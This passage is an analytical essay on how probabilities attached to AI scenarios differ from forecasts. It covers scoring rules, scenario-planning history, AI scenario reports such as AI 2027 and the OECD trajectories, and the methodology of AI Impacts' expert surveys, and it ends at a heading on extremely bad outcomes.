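# Scenario probabilities for AI as starting points for discussion rather than forecasts

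## What is a scenario probability, and how does it differ from a forecast?

A scenario probability is a percentage an analyst assigns to a scenario, a coherent description of one way the future could go. People who write about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often present several scenarios, from slow progress to machines that can do all human work, and state how likely they think each one is. They base the numbers on surveys of researchers, forecasting platforms and their own judgement.

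In a typical example, *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (2023), the economist Anton Korinek described three paths for the economy. In the first, AI raises productivity and displaced workers move into new and better jobs. In the second, AI gradually progresses over twenty years to artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning the ability to perform all human work tasks. In the third, it reaches AGI within five years. He estimated that each path had a probability greater than 10 percent.

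A scenario probability looks like a prediction, but many scenario writers say they are not predicting anything. Whether they can give a probability without making a prediction depends on the meanings of a few terms that people often use interchangeably.

### Scenarios, projections and forecasts

The word "scenario" came into planning from film and theatre, by way of Herman Kahn, who wrote about nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, repeat an account on which Kahn liked the word because it put the stress on making a story and less on forecasting. They also gathered 77 published definitions and counted the words in them. The definitions largely agree. A scenario concerns the future and forces outside the planner's control, takes the form of a story, is possible and plausible, and belongs to a set whose members differ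 in some way that matters. "Probable" does not appear among the commonest terms. (The absence of "forecast" from the list proves nothing, since Spaniol and Rowland removed statements about what scenarios are not before they counted.)

Climate researchers distinguish scenarios from forecasts more sharply. *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, from the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, describes a scenario as a believable, internally consistent picture of how the world might one day be, and adds that it is not a forecast. The McGuinness Institute (2022) collected such definitions and found the phrase "neither predictions nor forecasts" in both a later IPCC report and guidance on how companies should disclose climate risk.

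A projection, which sits between the two, is the computed result of a set of assumptions. CEOS's *Climate Projection* notes that those assumptions may or may not come true. A forecast is unconditional. The IPCC (2018) describes a climate forecast as an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve, usually in probabilities. On the IPCC's account, a projection becomes a forecast once somebody calls it "most likely", even if the figures stay the same.

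For AI, it is useful to define a forecast slightly more narrowly, as a probability that someone offers as their best estimate of what will happen, on a question that others can later check. This probability is subjective, meaning that it is a person's degree of belief in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. Scenario probabilities are usually subjective too, so they must differ from forecasts in whether others can check them and in what the speaker is prepared to answer for.

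### How checking works

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a company's revenue will pass a certain figure in 2028. Written resolution criteria specify in advance which accounts count and who decides the outcome. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, then grades the forecast by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecaster's penalty is 0.64 if revenue passes the figure and 0.04 if it falls short.

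This rule is "proper", which means that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating their true belief. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and states p, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The choice of p affects only the first term, which is zero only when p equals q, so exaggerating and hedging towards 50% both increase the expected penalty.

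One can learn little from a single score, because events with a 20% probability do happen. Over many questions, one can measure calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Suppose 20 out of 100 events occur. A forecaster who gave each event a 20% probability is perfectly calibrated and has an average penalty of 0.16. A second forecaster gave 80% to 20 of the events, of which 16 occurred, and 5% to the other 80, of which 4 occurred. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but has an average penalty of 0.07, because the scoring rule also gives lower penalties for separating likely events from unlikely ones.

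Calibration requires repeated forecasts. Wright and Goodwin, in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, cite weather forecasters as people who learn good calibration, and give quick feedback as a likely reason. For unique or unprecedented events, there are no past data against which to assess a probability, so nobody can know how much confidence it deserves. Wright and Goodwin distinguish this problem from ordinary wide uncertainty, since decision theory can handle a very wide spread of outcomes if the probabilities are reliable. A twenty-year AI scenario plays out only once, so nobody can tell whether its probability is reliable.

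### What a set of scenarios must satisfy

Assigning percentages to a set of scenarios makes sense only if exactly one of them must come true. The scenarios must therefore be mutually exclusive, so that no future is counted twice, and together they must cover every case, which in practice requires a "none of these" category. They also need a fixed date, because "AGI arrives" can never turn out false without a deadline.

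Korinek's set, designed for stress-testing economic policy, does not meet this standard. AGI in 2035 would come too late for the five-year scenario and well before the end of the twenty-year one. A world in which AI destroys many jobs without reaching AGI fits none of the three. In later slides from JVI, a training institute in Vienna, titled *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), the second scenario is widened to "AGI within 20 years" and the third is "AGI within 3-5 years". This closes the gap but makes the two scenarios overlap, since AGI in four years fits both. If somebody gave them probabilities of 30% and 15%, a reader could not tell whether the probability of AGI within twenty years was 30% or 45%.

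The claim that each scenario has a probability above 10% is modest enough to hold up fairly well despite these defects. The three minimums add up to just over 30%, which leaves plenty of room for cases that the set omits. If the scenarios exclude one another, none can reach 80%, because the other two together exceed 20%, so anyone who is 95% sure of business as usual disagrees with Korinek.

Exact percentages need scenarios that don't overlap and that together cover every outcome. Counting from the end of 2023, the scenarios could be AGI by the end of 2028; AGI between 2029 and the end of 2043; no AGI by the end of 2043, with most displaced workers in better jobs; and anything else. An analyst who gives the first three 15%, 40% and 30% has given the last one 15%, intentionally or not. It is probably wiser to think about that last scenario first. Wright and Goodwin note that people find it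 hard to list all the ways an outcome could come about, and that scenario planners who trace chains of causes forward from the present will leave out events that none of those chains lead to, such as a large meteor striking the Earth.

Some scenario sets deliberately cover only some of the possible futures. At an International Monetary Fund workshop, economists and AI specialists compared two five-year paths, one with uneven adoption of AI and one with runaway adoption. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) explain in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that both paths assume rapid progress in what AI can do. If an analyst assigned the paths probabilities of 60% and 40%, those would be conditional on that progress. If rapid progress had a 50% chance, the unconditional probabilities would be 30% and 20%, and the remaining 50% would belong to futures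 that the exercise left out.

### Why detail lowers the probability

Each detail an analyst adds to a scenario lowers its probability, because fewer possible futures match it. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 30% chance that AI systems do most AI research by the end of 2030 and, if they do, a 50% chance that one company leads its rivals by at least six months. The probability of both is 15%. Adding a theft of that company's best model, with a 40% chance given everything so far, lowers the probability to 6%. Adding a government takeover of the company, with a 25% chance given all of that, lowers it to 1.5%. Even twenty details that are each 90% likely given the earlier ones would cut a scenario's probability to about an eighth of its starting value.

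Wright and Goodwin describe the finding that people who imagine a sequence of events judge it more likely than the probabilities of the individual events allow, especially when each event causes the next. The causal links that make a scenario worth reading therefore also lead readers to overestimate its probability.

A percentage on a detailed story may refer to the story itself or to the broader combination of outcomes it illustrates. In the common planning method that Wright and Goodwin examine, a team picks two large uncertainties, takes two outcomes for each, and writes a story for each of the four combinations. The combinations can be exclusive and exhaustive, with percentages that add up to 100, but the stories cannot, because each has, in Wright and Goodwin's phrase, "an infinitesimal likelihood of actual occurrence". A percentage beside such a story makes sense only if the story represents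 a family of futures that share its main features, and the analyst has to say which features those are.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI scenario, tells the story of a fictional company whose AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at all tasks during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that they aim for predictive accuracy, and also that they depict one of many possible futures. By the definitions above, they offer a scenario as a forecast, but it is not obvious what they are forecasting. The probability that every event in the story will happen as described is close to zero, as they would surely agree.

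*AI 2027* is easy to misread even as a claim about timing. According to a note added later, 2027 was the modal year, meaning the single most likely one, and the medians, the dates by which the event was thought as likely as not to have happened, were somewhat later. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the same point and puts the median version of the story at around 2030 or 2031. The mode and the median can be years apart. If 2027 has a 15% chance, 2028 13%, 2029 12% and 2030 10%, with smaller amounts spread over later years, then 2027 is the likeliest year, but the median falls at the end of 2030 and the odds against 2027 are nearly six to one. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario's text for readability, suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that people think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Read literally, that means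 about a one in five chance that things move at least as quickly. This is a usable probability for the whole family of futures that move that fast, but not for the specific story.

### Two kinds of 20%

Some uncertainty comes from randomness in a process, and some, called epistemic uncertainty, comes from not knowing the facts. A single percentage does not show which kind it reflects.

One urn holds 20 red balls and 80 white ones. Another holds balls of only one colour, and there is a 20% chance that the colour is red. The probability of drawing a red ball is 20% for both urns. If you draw a red ball from each and put it back, the probability of drawing red again is still 20% for the first urn but 100% for the second.

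Scenario probabilities for AI partly reflect chance, since elections and accidents can go either way. But most of the uncertainty is about facts that nobody yet knows, such as how far present methods will go or how quickly firms will adopt them. One piece of news can therefore require a drastic revision to a probability that was reasonable when it was given.

### Discussion anchors

A stated probability can be useful even when the speaker doesn't claim it is calibrated. It is a discussion anchor when the speaker offers it to expose assumptions and find out where people disagree. The forum post *60+ Possible Futures* has roughly this purpose. It lists possible outcomes that are meant not to overlap and asks readers how much probability they put on each, to help them make their own thinking explicit.

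The speaker must still make the probabilities coherent. They must add up to 100% across a complete set of non-overlapping scenarios, and no scenario can be more likely than a broader one that includes it. The speaker must also give reasons for the probabilities and be ready to revise them if those reasons turn out to be wrong.

Revisions to a probability must be coherent too. Suppose an analyst gives a scenario a 20% probability and would raise it to 35% if AI systems were running whole research projects unaided by the end of next year. If the analyst thinks that development has a 40% chance, then they must lower the scenario's probability to 10% if it doesn't happen, because 0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 10% = 20%. An analyst who would raise the probability if it happened but leave it unchanged otherwise has contradicted the original 20%. A colleague can discover this in a few minutes of conversation,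 long before anyone knows the outcome.

The term "discussion anchor" is easily confused with the anchoring effect, the well-studied tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they saw beforehand. A speaker uses a discussion anchor on purpose, but it may well set off the anchoring effect in listeners.

### "20%, but this is not a forecast"

An analyst may write a probability beside a scenario without meaning anything by it. If the analyst would have been equally content to write a different number, such as 60%, the probability is uninformative.

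A second possibility is that the analyst is reporting a calculation, such as the average of three surveys. Demographers have long defended their population figures as calculations. In *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, Keyfitz (1984) explains that this makes the statistical agency responsible only for correctly calculating what follows from its assumptions, while the user is responsible for treating the result as a forecast. Only an arithmetic error can then make the figure wrong.

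Ahlburg and Lutz (1999), in *Introduction*, a chapter on rethinking population forecasts, reject the defence that projections are not forecasts. They point out that a demographer could publish any number of projections but publishes only a few, and they see no basis for that choice except that the central one seems the most likely to occur. The argument is weaker than it looks against scenarios themselves, since a planner may pick an unlikely scenario because it would be damaging. But it is strong against percentages, because an analyst who prints 20% rather than 60% has nearly always done so because 20% seemed closer to the truth, and that is a belief about the future whatever the label. The exceptions are numbers chosen for another purpose, such as an even split to open a meeting, and an honest analyst would state that purpose.

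An analyst who gives a scenario a 20% probability is ordinarily stating a degree of belief, which can be faulted before the outcome is known. The 20% may be inconsistent with the analyst's other numbers, or the reasons for it may rest on a false premise. It may also be insincere, for example if the analyst would privately refuse a bet on the scenario at ten to one, even though 20% corresponds to odds of only four to one. If the scenario happens, that alone does not refute the 20%, any more than it would refute a forecaster's 20%. Anyone can still apply the Brier score to it, provided the scenario has a date and clear criteria. By calling the number a starting point for discussion rather than a forecast, the analyst declines to claim that their numbers, taken together, match how often such things happen, and does not agree to be judged on that record.

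In the article, Korinek calls the charted paths of output and wages an illustration of possibilities, not a precise prediction. That disclaimer is fair because the paths are projections from a model. It doesn't apply to the "greater than 10 percent", which Korinek presents as a personal estimate made under great uncertainty and which should be judged as one.

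## Should scenarios carry probabilities at all?

Most of the planners who made scenarios famous refused to attach probabilities to them. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, traces the refusal to a few people who learned from one another. Herman Kahn regarded his scenarios of nuclear war as purely hypothetical and saw no need for probabilities. Ian Wilson at General Electric and Pierre Wack at Shell then adapted his method for business. Wilson's team wrote four futures for the American consumer market and gave them rough probabilities. Wack's team gave none, and Wack's version became the famous one. Wilson dropped probabilities after moving to SRI International, a research institute whose planners worked closely with Shell's. Peter Schwartz, who had worked at both SRI and Shell, continued to leave out probabilities at Global Business Network (GBN), a consultancy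 he co-founded in 1988, and wrote the book that most later practitioners learned from.

A rule can spread like this whether or not it is a good one, so it is worth going through the arguments for it.

### The case against probabilities

Wack left percentages out of his scenarios because he thought managers relied too heavily on financial and statistical forecasts, and percentages would have made the scenarios look like more forecasts. A colleague remembered him calling probability analysis "an enemy to thinking".

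An unlikely scenario may deserve more attention than a likely one because it would do more damage or open up a bigger opportunity. Planners in this tradition worried that managers would prepare only for the most likely scenario. That is a reason to consider probabilities together with consequences. If a precaution costs £1 million and would prevent a £20 million loss, it pays for itself on average whenever the loss has more than a 5% chance. A company should therefore prepare for a 10% scenario that brings such a loss, and it can ignore a 60% scenario that would cost it nothing. With no idea of the probability, it can't tell whether the precaution is worth the money.

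The planners' remedy was to treat all the scenarios as equally likely, so that managers would plan for each. But this also assigns probabilities, and arbitrary ones. If there are four scenarios, each gets 25%. If the team then splits one of them into two variants and treats all five as equally likely, the probability of the original scenario rises to 40%, although nobody has learned anything about it.

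A deeper objection is that assigning percentages requires a complete list of possible futures, which nobody can write. *The Scenario Culture* (2019), a paper on scenarios in climate, energy and law, calls probabilities "ill-defined" without such a list. Replacing detailed stories with broad bands, such as high, medium and low electricity prices, doesn't help with events that nobody has thought of.

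A "none of these" category makes room for events outside the listed scenarios. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, object that acknowledging unknown outcomes doesn't stop them from surprising us. They are right, but the category's probability can still be informative. An analyst who gives it 30% is warning readers not to rely too heavily on the list. However, it is hard to justify 30% over 10%, because the analyst has little to go on beyond how often earlier lists left out what happened.

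Opponents also say that probabilities extend past trends and so miss sudden changes. That is a good objection to extrapolation, but a probability that expresses a person's degree of belief can allow for sudden changes. The complaint that percentages look more precise than they are is harder to dismiss, and critics also make it about AI risk estimates in policy. Derbyshire and colleagues point out that an analyst may give an extreme outcome a low probability only because the available knowledge is poor. They favour stating the strength of that knowledge alongside the number.

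The last argument against probabilities is that asking for them may spoil a team's sense of common purpose. According to the planners Millett cites, teams can agree that a set of scenarios is plausible but rarely agree on how probable each one is. This is a real drawback for a company that uses scenarios to bring its managers together. But two managers may both call a scenario plausible when one gives it a 5% chance and the other 60%, and they will probably want to spend the company's money differently.

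### Millett's case for them

The opposing tradition also began at RAND, where two of Kahn's colleagues, Ted Gordon and Olaf Helmer, devised cross-impact analysis. Millett describes the version he used at Battelle, an American research organisation. A team picked up to 24 factors, listed two to four possible states of each by a target year, and gave each state a starting probability. The team then judged how much each state would raise or lower the chances of the others. Software used these judgements to push every probability up to 1 or down to 0, producing complete combinations of states, and ranked the combinations by how often they came up. Even with two states per factor, 24 factors have almost 17 million combinations, too many to assess by hand.

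A smaller example, with invented numbers, shows how judgements about influence change the probabilities. A team gives a severe shortage of AI chips a 40% chance and a stall in AI progress a 25% chance. If the two were unrelated, the chance of both would be 10%. But if the team thinks a shortage would raise the chance of a stall to 50%, the chance of both is 20%, which leaves only 5% for a stall without a shortage. If the team finds 5% too low, it has to change one of its earlier numbers.

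Millett calls such probabilities Bayesian, meaning that people revise them as they learn more. The term fits the later revisions better than the software's output, because running a team's opinions through a matrix adds no new evidence. The output shows only what those opinions together imply.

His best argument for probabilities doesn't depend on software. He reports that without probabilities, teams and executives don't treat scenarios equally. They come to favour the ones they find "most interesting", which tend to reflect the company's culture and wishful thinking. Probabilities force them to look at likely scenarios they would rather not think about, and to explain their judgements in a form that colleagues can criticize.

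Opponents of probabilities fear that managers who are given them will plan only for the most likely future, while Millett fears that without probabilities managers will plan for the future they prefer. A controlled comparison could test both claims, but Millett relies on his experience of more than 100 projects, most of which used probabilities, and the Shell tradition relies on its own experience in much the same way.

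Millett answers the question in his title with "Yes, when...". His conditions are that the team has enough time and money, that it is comfortable with Bayesian probabilities, and that the company's culture and managers are receptive to numbers. These all concern the organisation, and he sets no condition about the subject of the scenarios, such as whether the scenarios exclude one another or whether anyone knows enough about the subject for a probability to mean much.

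### Does "plausible" do a different job?

Planners who reject probabilities usually ask for plausible futures instead. They reason that far more futures are plausible than probable, so the word "plausible" should encourage people to consider more extreme ones. Derbyshire and colleagues tested this with 264 graduates recruited online.

Each participant saw diagrams of the forces that affect monthly Covid-19 deaths in England and the median UK house price, along with the figures for August 2021. They then gave a high and a low value for a date six or twelve months later, and were told to give "surprising", "plausible" or "probable" values, depending on their group. Whether the diagrams were simple or complex made no detectable difference.

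For house prices, which started at £264,244, the average gap between the high and low values was £174,000 to £213,000 in the "surprising" groups, £83,000 to £100,000 in the "plausible" groups and £66,000 to £85,000 in the "probable" groups. The "surprising" ranges were about twice as wide as the "plausible" ones, which were only a little wider than the "probable" ones. The evidence for a difference between "plausible" and "probable" is weak, because the reported p-value of 0.039 is for a one-sided test and a two-sided test would give about 0.08.

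The Covid results are weaker. "Surprising" produced the widest range overall, but among people who saw the complex diagrams it produced a slightly narrower one than "plausible". The overall effect came from the simple diagrams, where answers varied so much that a few enormous guesses probably raised the average. Derbyshire and colleagues found no significant difference between "plausible" and "probable" for Covid deaths, though this doesn't prove that people treat the words as synonyms.

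The experiment is still evidence against the view that asking for plausible futures is enough to broaden people's thinking. It is less informative about percentages, because none of the participants had to give one. They also worked alone for about twenty minutes, unlike experts in a workshop that lasts several days. Finally, a wider range is not necessarily more accurate.

A team can use both plausibility and probability, although planners have often treated them as competing approaches. It could first ask for surprising futures, so that nobody discards an idea too early, and then judge how likely each one is.

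### What happened when climate scientists left probabilities out

In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century and declined to call any of them the most likely. The decision was controversial. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues describe an important debate within the panel about how to present such uncertainties to decision-makers.

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider called for probabilities in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), arguing that to combat global warming, we must first assess how likely it is. Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely.

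The IPCC (2007) later summarized both positions. Schneider's side argued that if experts don't assign probabilities, decision-makers will do so themselves, without the techniques experts use to control known biases. The other side argued that climate change involves "deep uncertainty", meaning that the right models, the values to put in them and how their parts interact are unknown or in dispute, so probabilities elicited from experts may misrepresent how little anyone knows.

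The opponents' other main argument is that emissions depend on human choices, which don't have probabilities in the way that physical processes do. The strength of this argument depends on who wants the probabilities. *The Scenario Culture* notes that the world's governments together have a great deal of control over emissions, while a single business has very little. It would be odd for governments negotiating a treaty to ask how likely they are to sign it, since they are there to decide that. But a port authority choosing the height of a sea wall can't control global emissions, so it has to treat other people's choices as one more thing to predict.

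Schneider's side was right that users would supply their own probabilities. Climate modellers who wanted a probability range for future warming soon treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely, so their result depended partly on how many scenarios of each kind the IPCC had happened to write.

The public could also misread scenarios that came without probabilities. Live Science's *Catastrophic Climate Future* described a very high carbon dioxide level in the 2000 report as the worst case "if nothing is done". The description was fair, since the scenarios assumed no new climate policies, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that doing nothing would lead to the worst case.

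This kind of confusion was worse with RCP8.5, a later high-emissions pathway. Many people came to treat it as "business as usual", the future to expect without further action. In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that this was misleading and that the pathway was a highly unlikely worst case. They called for best-estimate probabilities for all emissions scenarios.

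In *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert (2020) opposed assigning probabilities to scenarios. Sea defences may have to last more than 50 years, and a single set of probabilities could give planners a false sense of certainty. They recommend looking for steps that work across many scenarios, then watching for agreed warning signs that it is time to change course. Planners can choose a step that makes sense in every scenario without knowing which scenario is most likely.

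This is good advice, but it doesn't entirely remove the need for probabilities. Planners must still decide which extreme scenarios to include, and protecting against all of them may cost more than they have. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios from probabilistic IAM simulations*, a later attempt to estimate how likely the climate pathways are, cites limited resources as one reason for doing so.

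The climate case suggests that leaving probabilities out doesn't prevent misreading. Including them might not have prevented it either, since people might have ignored or misunderstood the numbers. A simpler remedy would be for the IPCC to say that RCP8.5 is not among the most likely pathways, as Lawrence and colleagues agree it should. That statement would directly contradict the "business as usual" reading without requiring anyone to assign precise probabilities.

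### What AI scenario writers do now

Some AI scenarios come with probabilities. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* has a chapter on "projection probabilities", and some surveys ask experts how likely they think each scenario is. But several prominent groups have decided not to give probabilities.

Four recent sources present AI scenarios without attaching a likelihood to any of them, but their stated reasons differ. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives officials five futures to test their policies against. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four, written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reproduces those four in an assessment for governments. The Centre for Future Generations,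 a think tank in Brussels, completed a larger set in 2025.

| Source | Scenarios | Stated position on likelihoods |
|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | Five, from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off" | Outside the scope of the project |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates | The future of AI is too uncertain |
| Centre for Future Generations | Several groups, including "Plateau", "Arms Race" and "Take-off" | Considered and rejected, to keep attention on each possibility and the decisions that lead to it |
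| Bengio and colleagues | The OECD's four | Experts don't agree on which is likeliest |

The British scenarios couldn't carry percentages as they stand. They are not mutually exclusive, and the Government Office for Science expects the real future to mix elements of them or move from one to another. They also assume that the UK government does nothing, so any probabilities would depend on that assumption, even though the scenarios' main readers intend to act.

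These reasons are better than the office's more general reason for using scenarios, which is that collecting data or calculating probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty. The office updated its 2023 scenarios because it had learned so much since then. It also judges likelihoods elsewhere in the document, stating that AI capabilities will continue to increase and that AI systems will likely be even more autonomous by 2030.

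That effectively rules out the OECD's first scenario, in which progress halts at roughly the level of late 2025. The evidence supports the British view. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of software tasks that the best systems can complete about half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. Bengio and colleagues give the 2025 figure as 2.5 hours. By February 2026, when the OECD paper came out, it had reached 12 hours. A reader shown four scenarios all described as "plausible" cannot tell that one has become much harder to believe.

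Hobbs and colleagues had some information about likelihood when they wrote. The nine experts they interviewed had expectations for 2030 that matched the two middle scenarios, in which progress slows or continues. All nine thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible and had little confidence in their predictions. Still, it would have been useful to state beside the scenarios, without giving percentages, that most of the experts expected something in the middle.

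When scenarios come without probabilities, readers shouldn't infer them by counting scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations started with nine yes-or-no questions, which have 512 possible combinations of answers, and discarded the combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It also left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models and no large-scale misuse follows, "not because it is unlikely" but because it considered futures with misuse more important for policy. That is a sensible way to choose scenarios for planning, but it means that the number of bad outcomes in the set doesn't show how likely they are. Counting would also give the fastest trajectory a 20% chance in the British set and 25% in the OECD's, only because the British team wrote five scenarios and the OECD wrote four.

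The centre's appendix also contains a forecast for RE-Bench, a test of how well AI systems do machine-learning research. The median prediction on the forecasting platform Metaculus for the end of 2025 was 1.21, the same value the centre used for Take-off, its fastest scenario. A single benchmark in a single year is weak evidence about 2030, but a policymaker who assumed that Take-off was a remote extreme would have wanted to see this forecast beside the scenarios.

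Bengio and colleagues come closest to combining the two approaches. They assign no probabilities to the OECD's scenarios but report numerical forecasts on narrower questions. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments. Estimates rose to 18% on the assumption that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

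These are probabilities of an acceleration in AI progress, not of the fourth scenario, which also describes what AI can do in 2030. But they are more informative than saying that experts disagree. Both groups thought such an acceleration was much less likely than not, and neither thought it unlikely enough to ignore.

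## What do surveys of AI researchers measure?

Analysts who attach percentages to AI scenarios often start from the opinions of AI researchers. They usually take these from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Its best-known result is a 50% chance that by 2047 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. This estimate is an average of quick guesses by researchers who disagreed widely, and a small change in the question moves the date by decades.

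### From an invitation to a curve

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2023 wave in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in a journal in October 2025. They collected the names of researchers who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It offered $50, because a trial on a tenth of the list had shown that payment substantially raised the response rate. 2,778 people responded, or 15%, and the median response took an estimated 16 minutes.

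To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave most questions to a random subset of respondents. It asked each person about four of 39 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, so each task received about 250 answers. Because the subsets were random, each should resemble the whole sample.

Random assignment also let AI Impacts test the effect of wording. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities and estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimated the probabilities. The two versions should produce the same answers but don't. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the raw answers for machines that can do every task. With fixed probabilities, the median respondent put the 50%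 point 20 years away. With fixed years, the median respondent gave a 30% chance within 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

The next step turns each person's three answers into a curve showing the probability for every year. AI Impacts uses a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers, shape and scale. Suppose a researcher gives a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years comes close to all three answers, reaching 10% after 4.9 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 53. But a curve with only two adjustable numbers can't match every set of three answers. Adamczewski shows one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, where the fitted curve gives 99.98%. Using curves that pass through all three points barely changes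 the overall result.

Finally, AI Impacts averages the heights of all the curves in each year. The average for "every task" reaches 50% in 2047. This doesn't mean that half of the researchers expected such machines by then, and an average can also hide wide disagreement. When asked about the next 20 years, 15% of respondents gave a chance of 4% or less and another 15% gave 75% or more. The narrow band around the average curve in the published chart shows only how precisely the survey measured the average, though a casual reader could mistake it for agreement.

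### Four waves

The questions have stayed almost the same since 2016, so the waves show how opinion has moved.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| 10% chance that machines can do every task | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance that machines can do every occupation | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
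| 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The date by which surveyed researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years in the fourteen months that included the launch of ChatGPT. A change in the sample probably doesn't explain the larger shift. AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences in 2022 and from six venues in 2023, but in 2023 respondents from the original two conferences gave almost the same date as respondents from the other venues.

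Researchers' expectations for narrower tasks changed much less. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 waves, the 50% date moved one year earlier on average, though for 11 of them it moved later.

The date for every occupation has been even less stable, moving 26 years later and then 48 years earlier. One reason is that the average curve is so flat that a small change in the probabilities can move the date by decades. According to Adamczewski, AI Impacts' method puts the 80% point for occupations in 2843.

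AI Impacts has now published the 2024 wave of its survey as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". An analyst who cites the 2023 figures is reporting what researchers thought in October 2023, before three years of rapid progress.

Views on policy may have changed as well. In 2023, 35% of respondents said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The questions differ too much to show how far opinion moved.

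### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts asks about human-level AI in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" exists when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions are about feasibility, not adoption. The 2023 survey put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and on full automation of labor by 2116.

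The two answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, or is itself one large task. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, so full automation of labor should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Differences between the researchers who were asked each question can't easily explain the gap, since AI Impacts assigned the questions at random. The gap also exceeded sixty years in all three waves.

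Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, say they don't know why the forecasts for tasks and occupations differ, but list some possibilities. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so respondents who expected a war or a collapse would give later dates for occupations. But the average probability by 2051 was above 50% for tasks and only 20% for occupations. If the assumption about science were the only difference, researchers would have to give a major disruption roughly a 60% chance by 2051.

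Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations and mental work when they thought about tasks, but their answers give this only limited support. Before estimating a date for full automation, they named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Most often, they named one in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77). Healthcare, which involves a lot of physical work, came third (56).

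The order of the questions may matter more. People in the occupations group first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an especially difficult job to automate. People in the tasks group did not do this, so they could easily give an early date for "every task" without thinking of the hardest one. If this explanation is right, the occupations answer is the more carefully considered one, though it could equally be too late because respondents had one especially difficult job in mind. Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction and answered about adoption.

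In a third question, AI Impacts asked researchers how far their own area had advanced towards human-level performance since they began working in it. Extending that rate of progress in a straight line gave a median of 19 more years, which is closer to the answer for every task (24 years) than to the answer for every occupation (93 years). But many areas could reach human level long before machines can do everything, so this only weakly supports the earlier date.

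Scenario writers can get very different probabilities from the survey depending on which question they use. The estimated chance of human-level AI by 2047 is 50% when the question asks about tasks, but between 10% and 20% when it asks about occupations. Adamczewski looked at 20 publications that cited the survey and found that seven reported at least one of these results. Six gave only the tasks result and one gave both.

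Adamczewski combines the answers to both questions, weighting them equally and using medians instead of averages. This produces a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. A combined figure makes it harder for readers to pick the answer they prefer. However, 2073 is a compromise between two inconsistent sets of answers, and perhaps few respondents to either question hold that view.

### Extremely bad outcomes

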